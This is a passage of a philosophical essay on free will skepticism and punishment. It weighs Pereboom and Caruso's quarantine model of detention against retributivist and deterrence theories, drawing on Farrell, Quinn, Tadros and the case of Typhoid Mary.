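The reply also has trouble with institutions. McCloskey argues that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. Telishment is easy for the reply to reject because it requires an enormous secret, but Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, describes injustices that a legislature could commit openly. In one case, vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature bans blasphemy, and a ban enforced mostly by fines will satisfy enough of them to end the threat. A legislator who cares only about results should vote for the ban, although it punishes peaceful people to placate a mob.

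Byas also uses an argument from Saul Smilansky. Suppose a legislature lowers the standard of proof for stabbings. Courts then jail ten more innocent people a year, and the extra convictions prevent thirty stabbings. No official frames anyone, and everybody knows the rules. If thirty stabbings cause more misery than ten wrongful convictions, a utilitarian should support the change.

This may not be as shocking as framing a man, since any society that punishes people will convict some innocent ones. But most people would want the state to give special weight to not jailing the innocent, and simply adding up misery gives it none. Byas thinks that limiting what legislators may do by appealing to desert or forfeited rights might solve the problem, but would make the theory hard to distinguish from retributivism or a theory of rights. Free will skeptics can't appeal to desert. If they justify deterrence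 purely by its results, they can give innocent people strong protection in practice, but they can't rule out sacrificing them.

### Keeping desert for its effects

Some philosophers use a structure like Rawls's to defend desert itself. They hold that people can deserve blame or penalties under the rules of a practice, and that the practice's good effects justify those rules. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist who debated Caruso in the book *Just Deserts*, compares desert to penalties for fouls in sport, according to Maarten Boudry's blog. A footballer who trips an opponent deserves to concede a free kick. We can say so without a theory of ultimate free will, and the game is better for having the rule.

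Manuel Vargas defends moral blame in a similar way. He thinks that holding one another responsible is justified because it helps us recognise moral reasons and act on them. Victoria McGeer emphasises how blame can have this effect. When we resent what Cole did, we address him as someone who can understand why it was wrong and do better, and this can help him become such a person. Locking him up would also stop him from stabbing strangers, but it wouldn't help him understand why he shouldn't.

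Caruso objects, as he does to Sifferd, that penalties justified this way are incentives and not deserts. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, use the all-knowing judge who meets people after death to show that desert is missing. By then, treating Cole badly can have no further effects, so a theory based on effects seems to give the judge no reason to treat him worse than a gentler man. They also argue that if responsibility were only about useful sanctions, it would be hard to see why compatibilists and skeptics disagree, since skeptics already accept that sanctions can be useful. Why Evolution Is True's *Gregg Caruso on free will, the justice system, prisons* (2020) quotes Caruso's claim that Dennett also rejects basic desert and is more of a skeptic than he admits.

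Defenders of these views can reply that effects justify the rule, not each decision to apply it. A referee awards a free kick because a player tripped someone, not to discourage tripping, and he should do so even in the last minute of the last match anyone will ever play. He may not penalise a player who hasn't committed a foul, even if that would calm the crowd. Likewise, a judge could sentence Cole for what he did without considering whether the sentence will deter anybody.

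This is a good account of how judges should think, but it answers Cole less well. Unlike a footballer, who chooses to play and can at worst be sent off, Cole never agreed to the rules and may face ten years in prison. If he asks why, the judge can say that he stabbed someone. But if he asks why he should lose ten years for that when his violent temper was bad luck, the judge can only say that people are better off with the rule. They may be, but Cole could still complain that the state is using him for their benefit.

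### Whether skeptics are really compatibilists

Dennett may really be a skeptic, but Koons (2002), in *Is Hard Determinism a Form of Compatibilism?*, argues the converse, that skeptics who accept sanctions are really compatibilists. He imagines two men who don't help a child drowning in a shallow pool. The first wants to keep his trousers clean, and the second is chained to a tree. If determinism is true, neither could have done otherwise in exactly those circumstances, yet we blame only the first man. Koons thinks this is because education, praise or punishment could change how the first man behaves next time, whereas no amount of punishment will get a chained man into the water. As a rough test, he counts an act as free if such measures could change how the person behaves in future.

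Koons then tells a story about a community of determinists who stop believing in free will and give up blame and punishment. Crime gets out of control, so the elders bring back penalties purely for their effects. They find that punishing people chained to trees achieves nothing, and they decide that behaviour is "sanctionable" only if rewards, penalties or training could alter that type of behaviour. They now punish the same acts that compatibilists call free and wrong. Koons concludes that "sanctionable" is just their word for "free".

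The match isn't quite as neat as Koons suggests. Penalties can change how a three-year-old behaves, but few compatibilists would hold the child morally responsible. Koons answers that we do give small children time-outs, but that shows only that we train them, as we also train dogs. He could improve his test by requiring that a person be reasons-responsive. Caruso agrees that this ability matters, but he uses it to assess how dangerous people are and to choose preventive measures and rehabilitation for them, none of which requires supposing that they deserve to suffer.

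Even if skeptics and compatibilists agreed about every case, they might have different reasons. Koons considers a similar worry about two people who behave identically, one obeying God and the other following nature. He answers that once we give up the kind of freedom that determinism excludes, "free" can only mean that an act is a candidate for reward or punishment. Compatibilists who believe in basic desert will disagree, since they think Cole would deserve his sentence even if it did no good.

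Koons argues that his determinists could practice retributive punishment too. Without it, someone might kill his only relative for the inheritance, knowing he would go free because he had no more relatives to kill. But the elders don't need retribution as a reason to punish him, since they could punish him to deter other people with rich relatives. And if penalties stopped preventing crime, the elders would have no reason to keep them, while a retributivist would still want to punish Cole.

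Koons also says that anyone who calls the community's penalties unjust is treating its members as subject to moral demands, and that this would justify them in punishing people. That doesn't follow, because someone can have a duty without deserving to suffer for neglecting it.

His argument works better against skeptics whose views are close to Dennett's. If Dennett justifies a penalty by the effects of having a rule that imposes it, and a skeptic supports the same rule for the same reason, they may disagree only about whether to call the penalty deserved. But skeptics also disagree about which sanctions are acceptable. Corrado would allow intentionally harsh treatment to change an offender's behaviour, on the grounds that it benefits the offender, while Caruso rejects intentionally harsh treatment. They would still disagree about this if they both called themselves compatibilists.

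## Detention on the model of quarantine

Caruso would replace harsh treatment with detention modelled on the quarantine of people who carry dangerous infections. The idea is at least a century old. Clarence Darrow, an American defence lawyer, thought that heredity, surroundings and luck settle what people do, so no one is to blame for a crime. In *Crime*, Darrow (1922) still allows a community to restrain people who threaten it, but only in self-defence. He points out that society already confines people with deadly contagious diseases, that it pities them rather than hating them, and that it releases them without disgrace once they are safe.

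Courts treated criminals differently. *The Big Minority View* (Logan and Prescott, 2025) quotes Darrow's remark that a lawyer would sentence a man with typhoid to sixty days in jail, release him then even if he was worse, and hold him for the full sixty even if he was well after ten. Darrow wanted juries to decide only guilt, after which a board of "wise, tolerant, and humane" people would supervise the guilty in a hospital. He never worked out what the board could and couldn't do. In his book, Darrow compares a community defending itself to an animal that destroys whatever threatens its herd, and by that standard the state could kill Cole as readily as detain him.

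The psychiatrist Karl Menninger proposed a medical version in *Verdict Guilty Now What?* (Harper's Magazine, 1959). He recommended detaining convicted offenders for no fixed term while specialists studied them, treated them and found them a place in society. He was optimistic about how quickly this could work, because the average stay at the state hospital he knew best had fallen from five years to three months in a decade. But if genuine efforts to change an offender failed, society would have to keep him confined. Menninger developed the plan in his 1968 book *The Crime of Punishment*. According to Hallinan (1969) in *Crime, Punishment, and Psychiatry*, trials would establish the facts, and experts would decide how long to hold each prisoner based on his response to treatment. Dissent's *Preventive Detention* expressed surprise that a benevolent humanist like Menninger and a law-and-order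 attorney general both favoured preventive detention.

Menninger wasn't a free will skeptic, at least in the article, where he says that psychiatrists consider all offenders responsible. His plan does depend on the offender having something to treat. *The Quarantine Model and its Limits* (Lavazza, Levin and Farina, 2023) reports his view that most criminals have treatable mental disorders, but Cole may not have one.

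The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman avoided this problem. Lavazza and colleagues believe he was the first to draw the analogy with quarantine clearly, in 1979. He argued that if we have a right to quarantine carriers of serious diseases to protect people, then for the same reason we have a right to isolate people who are criminally dangerous. His argument doesn't require the dangerous person to be ill. *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (Schoeman, 1981), a reprint of his paper, is about civil detention, which could apply to people whom no court had convicted. Officials would reassess detainees often and release them once they posed no threat. The civil process would also spare them the stigma of a criminal one. But he thought a great deal depended on finding a valid test of how dangerous a person is. He also warned that noticing the similarity to quarantine isn't the same as recommending such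 detention.

From 2001 onward, Pereboom used the quarantine analogy to answer critics who said that free will skeptics couldn't deal adequately with crime. In a 2016 address, *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso set Pereboom's account within the ethics of public health and called the result the public health-quarantine model. He defended it in his 2021 book *Rejecting Retributivism*. His latest book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will*, is more about love, friendship and making good choices. In a podcast interview about that book, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, Carroll (2026) notes that Caruso doesn't object to enforcing the law, but thinks our view of people's choices should affect why and how we enforce it.

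### From the carrier to the offender

Pereboom gives the argument in *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, which Oxford University Press published in 2021. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out a similar version in steps. Combining the two gives roughly this:

1. A child was infected before birth with a deadly contagious virus. She isn't responsible, in any sense, for the danger she poses.
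2. The state may still quarantine her if other people would otherwise be in serious danger. The right to defend oneself and others justifies this.
3. So that right can justify detaining someone who isn't responsible for being dangerous.
4. A violent offender can be as dangerous to other people as the child is.
5. So even if no offender is responsible in the sense that basic desert requires, the state may detain a dangerous one, for the same reason and within the same limits.

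The third step matters most, since it challenges the common assumption that the state may lock Cole up because he was at fault for the stabbing. If the state may confine the child, detention doesn't always require fault, and a skeptic can deny that Cole deserves anything without giving up the reason for detaining him. Pereboom makes the same point with a serial killer who is too mentally impaired to be responsible for his crimes. He thinks the case for detaining this man is at least as strong as the case for quarantining a carrier, and suggests it may be stronger because it is worse to be the victim of an injustice than of a natural threat. That suggestion fits his example rather badly, since it isn't clear that a man this impaired commits an injustice.

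A utilitarian could accept the second step because quarantine does more good than harm. Caruso and Pereboom prefer to rely on self-defence, partly because far more people believe in a right of self-defence than in utilitarianism. Self-defence also sets limits. Just as health authorities may not quarantine someone for a mild illness, the state may not detain someone for a minor criminal tendency. For some minor crimes, perhaps the state could justify only monitoring. The health authorities also may not make the child's life any worse than safety requires. They should try to cure her, and the state should likewise try to rehabilitate Cole.

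Corrado has objected that the quarantine argument treats every offender as though he were ill. According to Lavazza and colleagues, Pereboom and Caruso reply that the conditions behind a crime needn't be illnesses, and may include too little sympathy for others or a strong tendency to blame other people when something goes wrong. The reply seems adequate, because the argument compares how dangerous people are, regardless of the cause.

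### The intruder

If self-defence justifies detaining Cole, it might seem to justify punishing him too, and the philosopher Daniel Farrell argued that it does. On his view, if you may harm an attacker to stop him, you may also threaten him with that much harm beforehand, and carry out the threat if he attacks anyway. The state can make such threats on everyone's behalf and punish people who ignore them.

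Pereboom answers with the example of a man who breaks into your house and clearly means to kill you. You may knock him out with a golf club if nothing milder would stop him, and you may warn him first that you will. He attacks anyway, but trips, and you pin him down and tie him up. It would now be wrong to knock him out, even though he ignored your warning, because self-defence permits only the least harm that you could reasonably think necessary, and you no longer need to hit him to protect yourself.

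An offender in custody is much like the intruder tied up on the floor. The state doesn't have to release Cole while he is likely to stab someone, just as you don't have to untie the intruder. But isolating Cole is enough to protect the people he threatens, so self-defence gives no reason to make him suffer as well.

Farrell might reply that threats stop working if nobody carries them out. But that is a reason to hit this intruder in order to deter the next one, which is manipulative use of the first. For this reason, Farrell accepts that his theory doesn't extend to full general deterrence.

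Pereboom seems right about the golf club, but the example could make detention look milder than it is. Most people would rather take a blow to the head than spend ten years in a locked building, however comfortable. Even the least harmful way to protect people can do great harm. Also, you would keep the intruder tied up only until the police arrived. The state has nobody to hand Cole over to, so it has to judge for itself how long his past attacks remain evidence that he is dangerous.

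### Protecting people who pose no threat

Utilitarians had trouble explaining why a sheriff may not frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Caruso thinks his model rules this out, because it includes what he calls the conflict resolution principle. It lets the state limit a person's liberty to deal with a serious danger to the public, but only under three conditions:

- Limiting it must accord with the right of self-defence and the prevention of harm to others.
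- The state must apply this right to an individual threat, and must match the restriction to the danger posed by that threat and not by some unrelated one.
- The state must follow least infringement, choosing the least restrictive measure that will protect the public.

The sheriff's plan fails the first condition because the man he wants to frame isn't dangerous, so no one needs defending against him. If the sheriff says he is defending the people the rioters would kill, his plan fails the second condition, because the danger comes from the rioters. Corrado doubts that self-defence has clear moral boundaries, and asks what would stop the state from threatening a potential offender's innocent family if that prevented a great deal of harm. Caruso again answers that the family isn't the source of the danger. He could also use this answer against the legislature that bans blasphemy to placate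 vigilantes, because the vigilantes are the source of the danger.

This protects the innocent man much better than Bentham's theory does, because the protection doesn't depend on whether the truth would come out or whether the public would lose faith in the courts. As Caruso states it, the principle has no exception for extreme cases. That makes it stricter than the views of Ross and Tadros, who both think that preventing a very large number of deaths can override the protection. Someone who thinks the sheriff should give in when a million lives are at stake would have to add an exception and say where it begins.

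The principle gives less protection to a harmless man who looks dangerous. Ordinary quarantine often confines people who turn out to be healthy. *Quarantine and its legal dimension* (2020) warns that a person who develops symptoms in quarantine can infect the others there, so at least some of them must have been no threat when they entered. The authorities can say that each of them might have caught the disease, and that this risk is enough to count as an individual threat. That seems reasonable for a few weeks of quarantine. But if a risk is enough, the state could meet the second condition while detaining a man who would never have hurt anyone, as long as it had evidence that he might.

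### Life in detention and the prevention of crime

Caruso wants detainees to live as normally as possible. Under his principle of normality, Cole would lose his liberty and no other right. He could vote, see a doctor, take classes and phone his friends, and he would have as much control over his daily life as public safety allowed. The state would have to show regularly that he was still dangerous enough to hold. These conditions resemble those that *Quarantine and its legal dimension* sets for quarantining the sick, which include meeting people's medical and social needs and applying the rules fairly and openly. Conditions in most prisons are very different, and according to Caruso, Pereboom's account wouldn't justify holding anyone in the most common kinds of prison in our society.

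Detainees would also get help to change. Pereboom says several kinds of rehabilitation have proved effective, including cognitive and behavioural therapy, and he also mentions omega-3 supplements and non-invasive brain stimulation. Treatments that act directly on the brain raise a worry for a theory that stresses respect for detainees. Lavazza and colleagues report that Pereboom and Caruso share this worry and would always first try methods that appeal to a person's reason. This leaves open what the state should do if those methods fail and Cole refuses the others. It could accept his refusal, but then he might stay in detention much longer.

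Caruso thinks the state should see detention as public health officials see quarantine, as something to use only when prevention has failed. He would make prevention a primary function of the criminal justice system. Poverty, homelessness, abuse, addiction, mental illness and unequal schooling contribute to crime, and he argues that much the same conditions damage people's health. He therefore wants governments to tackle both problems together, and has made eight broad policy proposals for doing so.

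He also regards this as a matter of justice. Following the ethicists Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, Caruso holds that a decent life requires enough of six things: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment to others, personal security and respect. A just society ensures that everyone has enough of each. If Cole's father beat him throughout his childhood, Cole lacked at least security and respect, and society should have prevented that even if he had grown up to be gentle.

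Some evidence suggests that prevention could reduce crime. Logan and Prescott cite a Brazilian study of 1,905 young people that examined 22 potentially changeable features of their childhoods and families. Early poverty was the only one significantly associated with a criminal conviction seven years later. The researchers estimated that preventing child poverty would avoid nearly a quarter of the convictions. This assumes that poverty itself caused them, rather than something else about the poorer families. The study also gives little guidance on what to do besides reducing poverty.

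A retributivist could support every part of this programme, since someone who thinks criminals deserve punishment can also think fewer children should grow up poor. Retributivists would probably see the programme as separate from the question of what to do with Cole, and in one respect they would be right, because he has already grown up and attacked two people. But his childhood may affect how the state should treat him. If public officials knew about the beatings and did nothing, they helped to make him dangerous. They may still detain him, since the next person he might stab needs protection just as much, but they have an additional reason to make his detention as bearable as they can.

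### Carriers who can control the danger

The infected child endangers people just by being near them, whereas Cole has to decide to stab someone. Corrado bases an objection on this difference. He says we have an uncontroversial right to quarantine people only if they can't control the spread of their disease in response to a threat of punishment. We don't quarantine people with HIV, he says, because the threat of punishment is enough to stop them from passing it on. Cole can respond to threats too, so on Corrado's view he is more like someone with HIV than like the child, and the comparison with quarantine doesn't justify detaining Cole.

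Governments have in fact isolated people with HIV. Cuba sent diagnosed patients to a sanatorium from 1985 to 1994, according to *Recommendations for increasing the use of HIV/AIDS resource allocation models*. *Reshaping the narrative*, a history of HIV and public health in Sweden, reports that a law modified in 1988 allowed the authorities there to isolate people with HIV indefinitely. Corrado could reply that such policies were controversial. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Sweden for isolating one man. According to *XDR-TB in South Africa*, an article about drug-resistant tuberculosis, the court held that the authorities should have isolated him only after considering milder measures and finding them insufficient.

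The court's reason is very close to Caruso's. He agrees that it matters whether carriers can control transmission, but he thinks Corrado has misunderstood why. People with HIV can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by avoiding unprotected sex and unclean needles. Because this restricts them much less than quarantine would, the principle of least infringement rules quarantine out, and the state should presume that they are harmless. Being able to take precautions doesn't require the sort of free will that skeptics deny. Caruso thinks self-defence could justify quarantining a carrier who refused to take them, as he believes it did for Typhoid Mary.

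Typhoid Mary was Mary Mallon, a cook in New York who carried typhoid without being ill. *The Budapest Congress*, a page of medical news from the time, reports that she had worked for eight families in eight years, and that typhoid had broken out in seven of them within weeks of her arrival. Investigators traced at least 26 cases to her. The authorities isolated her on an island in 1907. The ABA Journal's *March 20, 1907* says no one ever charged her with a crime, but a court refused to free her when she petitioned two years later. The judge expressed sympathy but said he had to protect the community.

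After nearly three years the city let Mallon go, on condition that she stopped handling other people's food, followed simple hygiene rules and reported every three months. She went back to cooking under assumed names. In 1915 investigators found her in the kitchen of a maternity hospital. The National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Typhoid Mary/Mary Mallon* says that at least 25 people there caught typhoid during her three months in the job, and that two of them died. The city sent her back to the island, where she lived until her death in 1938.

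Mallon's case suggests how Caruso could answer Corrado about Cole. Before he had attacked anyone, Cole was like a carrier who could take precautions, and the state should have presumed that he would. Now that he has committed two stabbings and said he will probably do it again, he is more like Mallon in 1915. He can still respond to reasons, but the state has good evidence that he won't respond to them well enough.

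Mallon's case is an imperfect comparison because she broke a promise and hid her identity. Some people may accept her second isolation partly because they feel she brought it on herself. A skeptic can't rely on that feeling, so the infected child is a better test of whether blameless people may be detained.

It is also doubtful that New York chose the least restrictive measure. *Typhoid Control in an Era of Antimicrobial Resistance* points out that most typhoid carriers stayed in their communities if they agreed to take precautions such as not preparing food for a living. National Geographic's *Typhoid Mary's tragic tale exposed the health impacts of 'super-spreaders'* says that Mallon had no other skills and wasn't convinced that she was a danger. Other domestic work paid significantly less. Caruso's principles would have required the city to try training her for a different job or paying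 her not to cook, which might have protected its residents without isolating her for more than twenty years.

Corrado still has a good point about threats. Suppose a threat of three months in jail would stop an offender from attacking anyone again, and without it the state would have to detain him for years. The threat then seems much less restrictive than detention. Caruso can accept some threats, such as warning a carrier that the city will isolate her if she keeps cooking, because carrying out the warning would protect people. But he can't let the state jail someone who is no longer dangerous just because it threatened to, for the same reason you may not hit the intruder once you have tied him up. Some offenders might therefore be worse off under his model than under a system of short, fixed punishments. Cole probably wouldn't be one of them, since he has already ignored legal threats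 twice.

### The murderer who is no longer dangerous

Suppose a man poisons his brother after a lifelong feud. He has never wanted to hurt anyone else, and every expert who examines him agrees that he never will. Pereboom's second version of the intruder story fits this case. The intruder is after your friend, and he kills her before you can stop him. Then he loses his balance and falls, and you tie him up. Pereboom says that self-defence still doesn't allow you to knock him out, because knocking him out can't prevent a killing that has already happened. You may keep him tied up to protect yourself and other people. But if you knew that he would never attack again, you would have no defensive reason to keep him tied up. By the same reasoning, the state would have to let the poisoner go.

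Caruso accepts a milder version of this conclusion. A retributivist might keep a 75-year-old murderer in prison because he deserves it, but Caruso would ask how likely he was to reoffend. The United States Sentencing Commission has found that older offenders are substantially less likely to reoffend than younger ones. Caruso would release most elderly prisoners, perhaps with some help and supervision, while Darrow thought prisons could safely release all of them. Caruso also cites an estimate by the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute, that 14 percent of American prisoners, about 212,000 people, had already served long sentences and could go free with little or no risk to the public.

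Many people would accept releasing prisoners who are no longer dangerous after serving thirty years. Releasing the poisoner is harder to accept because he might serve no time at all. In practice a court would be slow to believe he was harmless, since the murder is strong evidence that he isn't. But Caruso puts the burden of proof on the state, and suggests it should justify continued detention with evidence such as violence in custody or credible threats. The state might have no such evidence against the poisoner, who could behave well in custody and threaten no one.

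Skeptics can still demand an explanation or an apology from him after his release. Pereboom thinks this kind of protest can also repair relationships and let victims keep their sense of integrity. Logan and Prescott recommend restorative justice, which brings offenders together with the people they have harmed to talk about what happened and, if possible, reconcile. The brother's widow might want the poisoner to explain himself to her in person, but she might also think it outrageous that he could go home afterwards. Pereboom would allow modest extra penalties to deter others, but Caruso would not.

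A skeptic can say that the widow's outrage comes from a mistaken belief that the poisoner deserves to suffer. That would answer the retributivist, but the widow could have another complaint that doesn't depend on desert. Lavazza and colleagues argue that the quarantine model may encourage certain crimes. A killing like this one seems a likely example, for the reason Koons gave about the man who kills his only relative for the inheritance.

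## General deterrence without desert

The man who poisoned his brother will never hurt anyone again. But if he goes home after his trial, some other people who hate their brothers may conclude that they would face little punishment for a single murder. Sending him to prison for a few years might change their minds. A retributivist can say that he deserves those years, and Nelkin would let the state use a deserved penalty to deter other people. A free will skeptic has to explain why the man should lose years of his life because of what strangers might do.

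Bronsther (2018), in *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, calls this the "Means Problem" and considers it the central challenge of criminal law theory. He starts from the principle that we must not sacrifice people to reduce harms or threats they aren't responsible for. The poisoner is responsible for one death but doesn't seem responsible for next year's poisonings. A defender of deterrence can try to connect him to those later crimes, argue that a modest penalty doesn't sacrifice him, or argue that he would agree to it if he thought about it fairly.

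### Making up for added danger

In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell (1990), whose theory Pereboom challenged with the intruder example, tries to make the connection through self-defence. Farrell begins with a principle about who should bear a harm that someone has to bear. If a man knowingly does wrong and this forces a woman to choose between harming him and suffering harm herself, she may justly harm him, as long as the harm is roughly proportional to what she would otherwise suffer. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, defends the same principle and stresses that it is about fairness, not desert. Whether or not the attacker deserves to suffer, he made it inevitable that someone would, so it is fairer that he should.

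This explains why you may hit a man who is attacking you. Farrell then points out that an attack can also leave you in more danger from other people. If you live in a place with no police or courts, and you do nothing after a man beats you up, a neighbour who would never have dared to attack you may decide you are an easy victim. If retaliating is the only way to become as safe as you were before, your attacker has again forced you to choose between harming him and being harmed, so Farrell's principle permits you to retaliate. He assumes that a higher risk of attack is itself a harm.

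Pereboom thinks that harming the attacker for this reason removes a threat, and so isn't manipulative use. That seems doubtful, because if your attacker vanished overnight, your neighbour would still think you were an easy victim, so you need to use the attacker to warn your neighbour. Farrell's argument is better understood as a reason why this manipulative use may be fair, namely that the attacker caused the danger that harming them removes.

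The principle doesn't allow very much. If nobody saw the attack, you are no more vulnerable to other people than before, so you may not retaliate just because a reputation for violence would be useful. If one blow would restore your old level of safety and three would make you safer than ever, you may strike only once. Suppose the courts let Cole go and the newspapers report it. A few hot-tempered readers may become slightly more likely to pull a knife, and the principle would let the state give Cole whatever sentence would bring the risk back down. Nobody knows how long that sentence would be, but it might be quite short, since one unpunished stabbing probably makes little difference in a country that punishes most of the others.

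Phillip Montague applies the principle to the whole system of punishment. According to Cogley, he argues that some people will suffer whatever the state does, and that punishment shifts some of that suffering from innocent victims to wrongdoers, which is fairer. David Boonin objects that if the state threatened offenders' children as well, it might save five other innocent people for every innocent child it harmed. Cogley replies that the principle allows us to shift a harm only onto people who are to blame for that very harm. In an example he borrows from Deirdre Golash, Charles Manson's cellmate threatens your life, and you may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, even though Manson is a murderer.

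This is a good reply to Boonin, but it makes general deterrence harder to defend. Unless Cole's crime encouraged a stranger to stab someone, Cole has no more to do with that stabbing than Manson does with his cellmate's attack. So the principle lets the state use Cole to prevent crimes he made more likely, but not crimes people would have committed anyway.

Farrell also says that the wrongdoer must be "causally and morally responsible" for the added danger. Suppose a sleepwalker knocks you down, and a bully who sees it decides that you are an easy victim. Hitting the sleepwalker might deter the bully, but most people would think you shouldn't. A retributivist will say this is because the sleepwalker doesn't deserve it. Farrell could say instead that an ordinary attacker had a chance to avoid the harm by leaving you alone, while the sleepwalker had none. Skeptics can accept this if moral responsibility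 means only being reasons-responsive. But if it was partly luck that Cole didn't use this ability better, they still have to explain why having it should make him liable, meaning that the state may harm him to deter others without wronging him.

### The right to threaten

Most people want the state to do more than cancel out the extra danger each offender creates. Warren Quinn argued that it may, because people have a right to protect themselves with threats. *The right to threaten and the right to punish* (1994), the version of his article in his collected essays, explains why the state's right to punish is puzzling. Parents may punish children because parents are responsible for raising them to be civilised adults. A liberal state isn't responsible for improving adults' characters, so its right to punish them must come from somewhere else.

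Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, imagines a machine that identifies people who commit crimes and automatically penalises them, and that no one can switch off once it is running. He argues that we could install such machines to protect ourselves, and that setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent to installing them. As Farrell explains, the idea is attractive because installing the machine doesn't itself hurt anyone. It makes attacks on innocent people less likely, and the only people it puts at risk are those who go on to attack someone, which they have no right to do. Quinn concludes that if threatening Cole with a penalty didn't violate his rights, imposing it doesn't either.

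Although Quinn defends deterrence, he doesn't think the state may punish Cole solely to deter other people. He agrees with Kantians that this would use Cole as a means. In his theory, the right to punish Cole comes from the right to make the threat that Cole ignored. But Otsuka (1996) argues in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* that the right of self-protection Quinn relies on also allows a victim to punish an attacker to deter others, and allows officials to do so on other people's behalf.

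Cogley objects that the people who install the machine foresee but don't intend the harm to offenders, whereas a judge who sentences Cole intends to harm him. Farrell makes the related objection that the machine involves only one decision to justify, while an ordinary threat involves a second because somebody has to decide later whether to carry it out.

Farrell shows why this matters with a story about two people on a desert island. You expect the other man to try to kill you, so you threaten to kill him if he does. He tries and fails. Then he has a complete change of heart, and you get conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. Farrell thinks you were right to threaten him, but that killing him now would be wrong unless you rely on some retributive assumption. This seems correct, and it suggests how desert could slip into Quinn's theory. Many people will feel that a man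 who ignored a fair warning has no right to complain about the penalty, but when the penalty would protect nobody, that feeling seems to be just the belief that he deserves it.

Farrell therefore thinks a threat matters only if there is still a protective reason to carry it out. Suppose his first principle would let you lock up an attacker for six months, which would offset the danger he caused. You threatened him with two years, about what it would take to deter him from attacking you again. Farrell thinks you may lock him up for two years, although it would have been wrong to do so without the threat.

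The attacker could complain that you need to protect your credibility only because you put it at risk by threatening him. Farrell replies that if it were wrong to carry out threats, decent people would be easy targets because nobody would believe their threats. Either innocent people must live with a higher risk of attack, or people who attack them after a warning must face a higher risk of punishment. He thinks it is fair to put the higher risk on the attackers.

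This argument could justify a prison sentence for the poisoner. He isn't dangerous, but other would-be poisoners may stop believing the state's threats if it lets him go. The sentence could be heavy, because Farrell says the limits on what we may threaten are the same as the limits on direct self-defence, and we may kill a man to stop him from killing us. In practice the sentence would often have to be much lighter, because on Pereboom's reading of the theory the state may threaten only the least harm that would work. If a month in prison would deter car thieves, the state may not threaten two years.

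A penalty can be too severe even if people were warned about it. According to Cogley, Larry Alexander argued that he could protect his rose bushes by moving them to an island surrounded by sharks, as long as he warned thieves about the sharks. If so, Alexander thought, he could also leave the roses where they were and dig a shark-filled moat around them. Boonin concludes that a self-defence theory would then allow the death penalty for stealing roses. Cogley answers that the cases differ in relevant ways, for example because the island's sharks were already there and a thief has to trespass to reach the moat. Anyone who still finds the moat excessive, as most people would, must think that a thief can be fairly warned and still suffer far too much. So Farrell needs his proportionality limit, which he admits he hasn't worked out in detail.

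His argument also depends on the view that when someone must bear a risk, it should be attackers rather than innocent people. A retributivist would say that attackers deserve to bear it. A skeptic can say that they could have avoided it by obeying the law, which isn't true of a child infected before birth. This difference holds without basic desert, but it depends on how good a chance the person had to obey, and a man with Cole's temper probably finds a warning harder to heed than most people do.

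### What wrongdoers owe

Tadros tries to connect offenders to later crimes through duties. He uses three versions of the case of the massive man and the trolley, which Pereboom quotes. In all of them, Dorabella can save five people only by throwing Fiordiligi off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. The versions differ in how Fiordiligi is involved:

- **Bystander:** He has nothing to do with the trolley.
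- **Wrongdoer:** He started the trolley because he would enjoy seeing the five die.
- **Manipulated wrongdoer:** He started it for the same reason, but scientists had manipulated his brain to make sure that he would. Like Plum, he still meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility.

Tadros thinks it would be wrong to throw the bystander off the bridge but permissible to throw the wrongdoer. Perhaps we agree about the wrongdoer only because we think he deserves it. The case of the manipulated wrongdoer tests this, because Tadros and Pereboom both think the manipulation prevents him from deserving harm. Tadros believes Dorabella is permitted to throw him too. If that is right, a person can be liable to manipulative use without deserving to suffer.

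Tadros explains that the manipulated man has a much stronger reason than a bystander to save the five, because otherwise he will have killed them. If he could save them by making a moderate sacrifice, he would have to do it. Tadros adds that throwing him off the bridge harms him no more than he would have to accept for their sake anyway, so he has little to complain about. But death is more than a moderate sacrifice, so the explanation works only if the man ought to give his life for the five, and that is harder to believe when scientists have tampered with his brain.

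Pereboom used to feel strongly that it was wrong to throw the manipulated man off the bridge. He changed his mind after developing a new view of defensive killing, on which anyone who wrongfully poses a lethal threat is liable to be killed to stop it. He doesn't think it matters that this trolley is already moving, whereas in most examples of self-defence the defender kills an attacker before he shoots or stabs anyone. But Pereboom has to say that the man acts wrongfully, which is awkward for skeptics who doubt that anyone could act wrongly if determinism were true.

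It is unclear how much these intuitions can support. Elzein mentions evidence that people are more willing to sacrifice even an innocent bystander when the case involves shoving him into a suicide bomber to save a crowded bus. If such details can change people's judgments about a bystander, we should be careful about relying on their reactions to a man who has been manipulated.

Cole's case also differs from all three. Throwing Fiordiligi off the bridge stops the trolley he started, but imprisoning Cole won't heal the man he stabbed, and the stabbings it might prevent would be committed by other people. Tadros responds that people who injure someone owe that person more than others do. If a lorry driver, Dave, injures Veronica through no fault of his own, he has a stronger duty to help her than a passer-by does. If he injures her voluntarily, his duty is stronger still and requires more of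 him, even if factors beyond his control determined what he did. Cole can't undo the stabbing, but he can help to keep his victim safe from now on. Tadros thinks wrongdoers owe their victims this protection, and that the state may make Cole provide it by serving a sentence that deters other attackers.

The penalty could be severe, because its limit is how much Cole would have to sacrifice to protect his victim. If he ought to take a serious injury to save that man from another stabbing, several years in prison might not be too much. But most of the people his sentence protects will be strangers to him. And a murderer can no longer protect his victim, so the theory has to explain who the poisoner owes anything to.

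Bronsther has a different duty theory that avoids both problems. He thinks we are safe mainly because most people obey the law without police watching them. When you park your car, you rely on other people not wanting to steal it. Every offender makes everyone a little less safe, much as each factory adds a little to the smog. Bronsther argues that the state may use an offender to reduce future crime as a way of repairing his contribution to past crime. The poisoner would owe this to everyone, even though he is no longer dangerous and his brother is dead. Bronsther thinks the state may also punish offenders in self-defence if they are still committed to crime.

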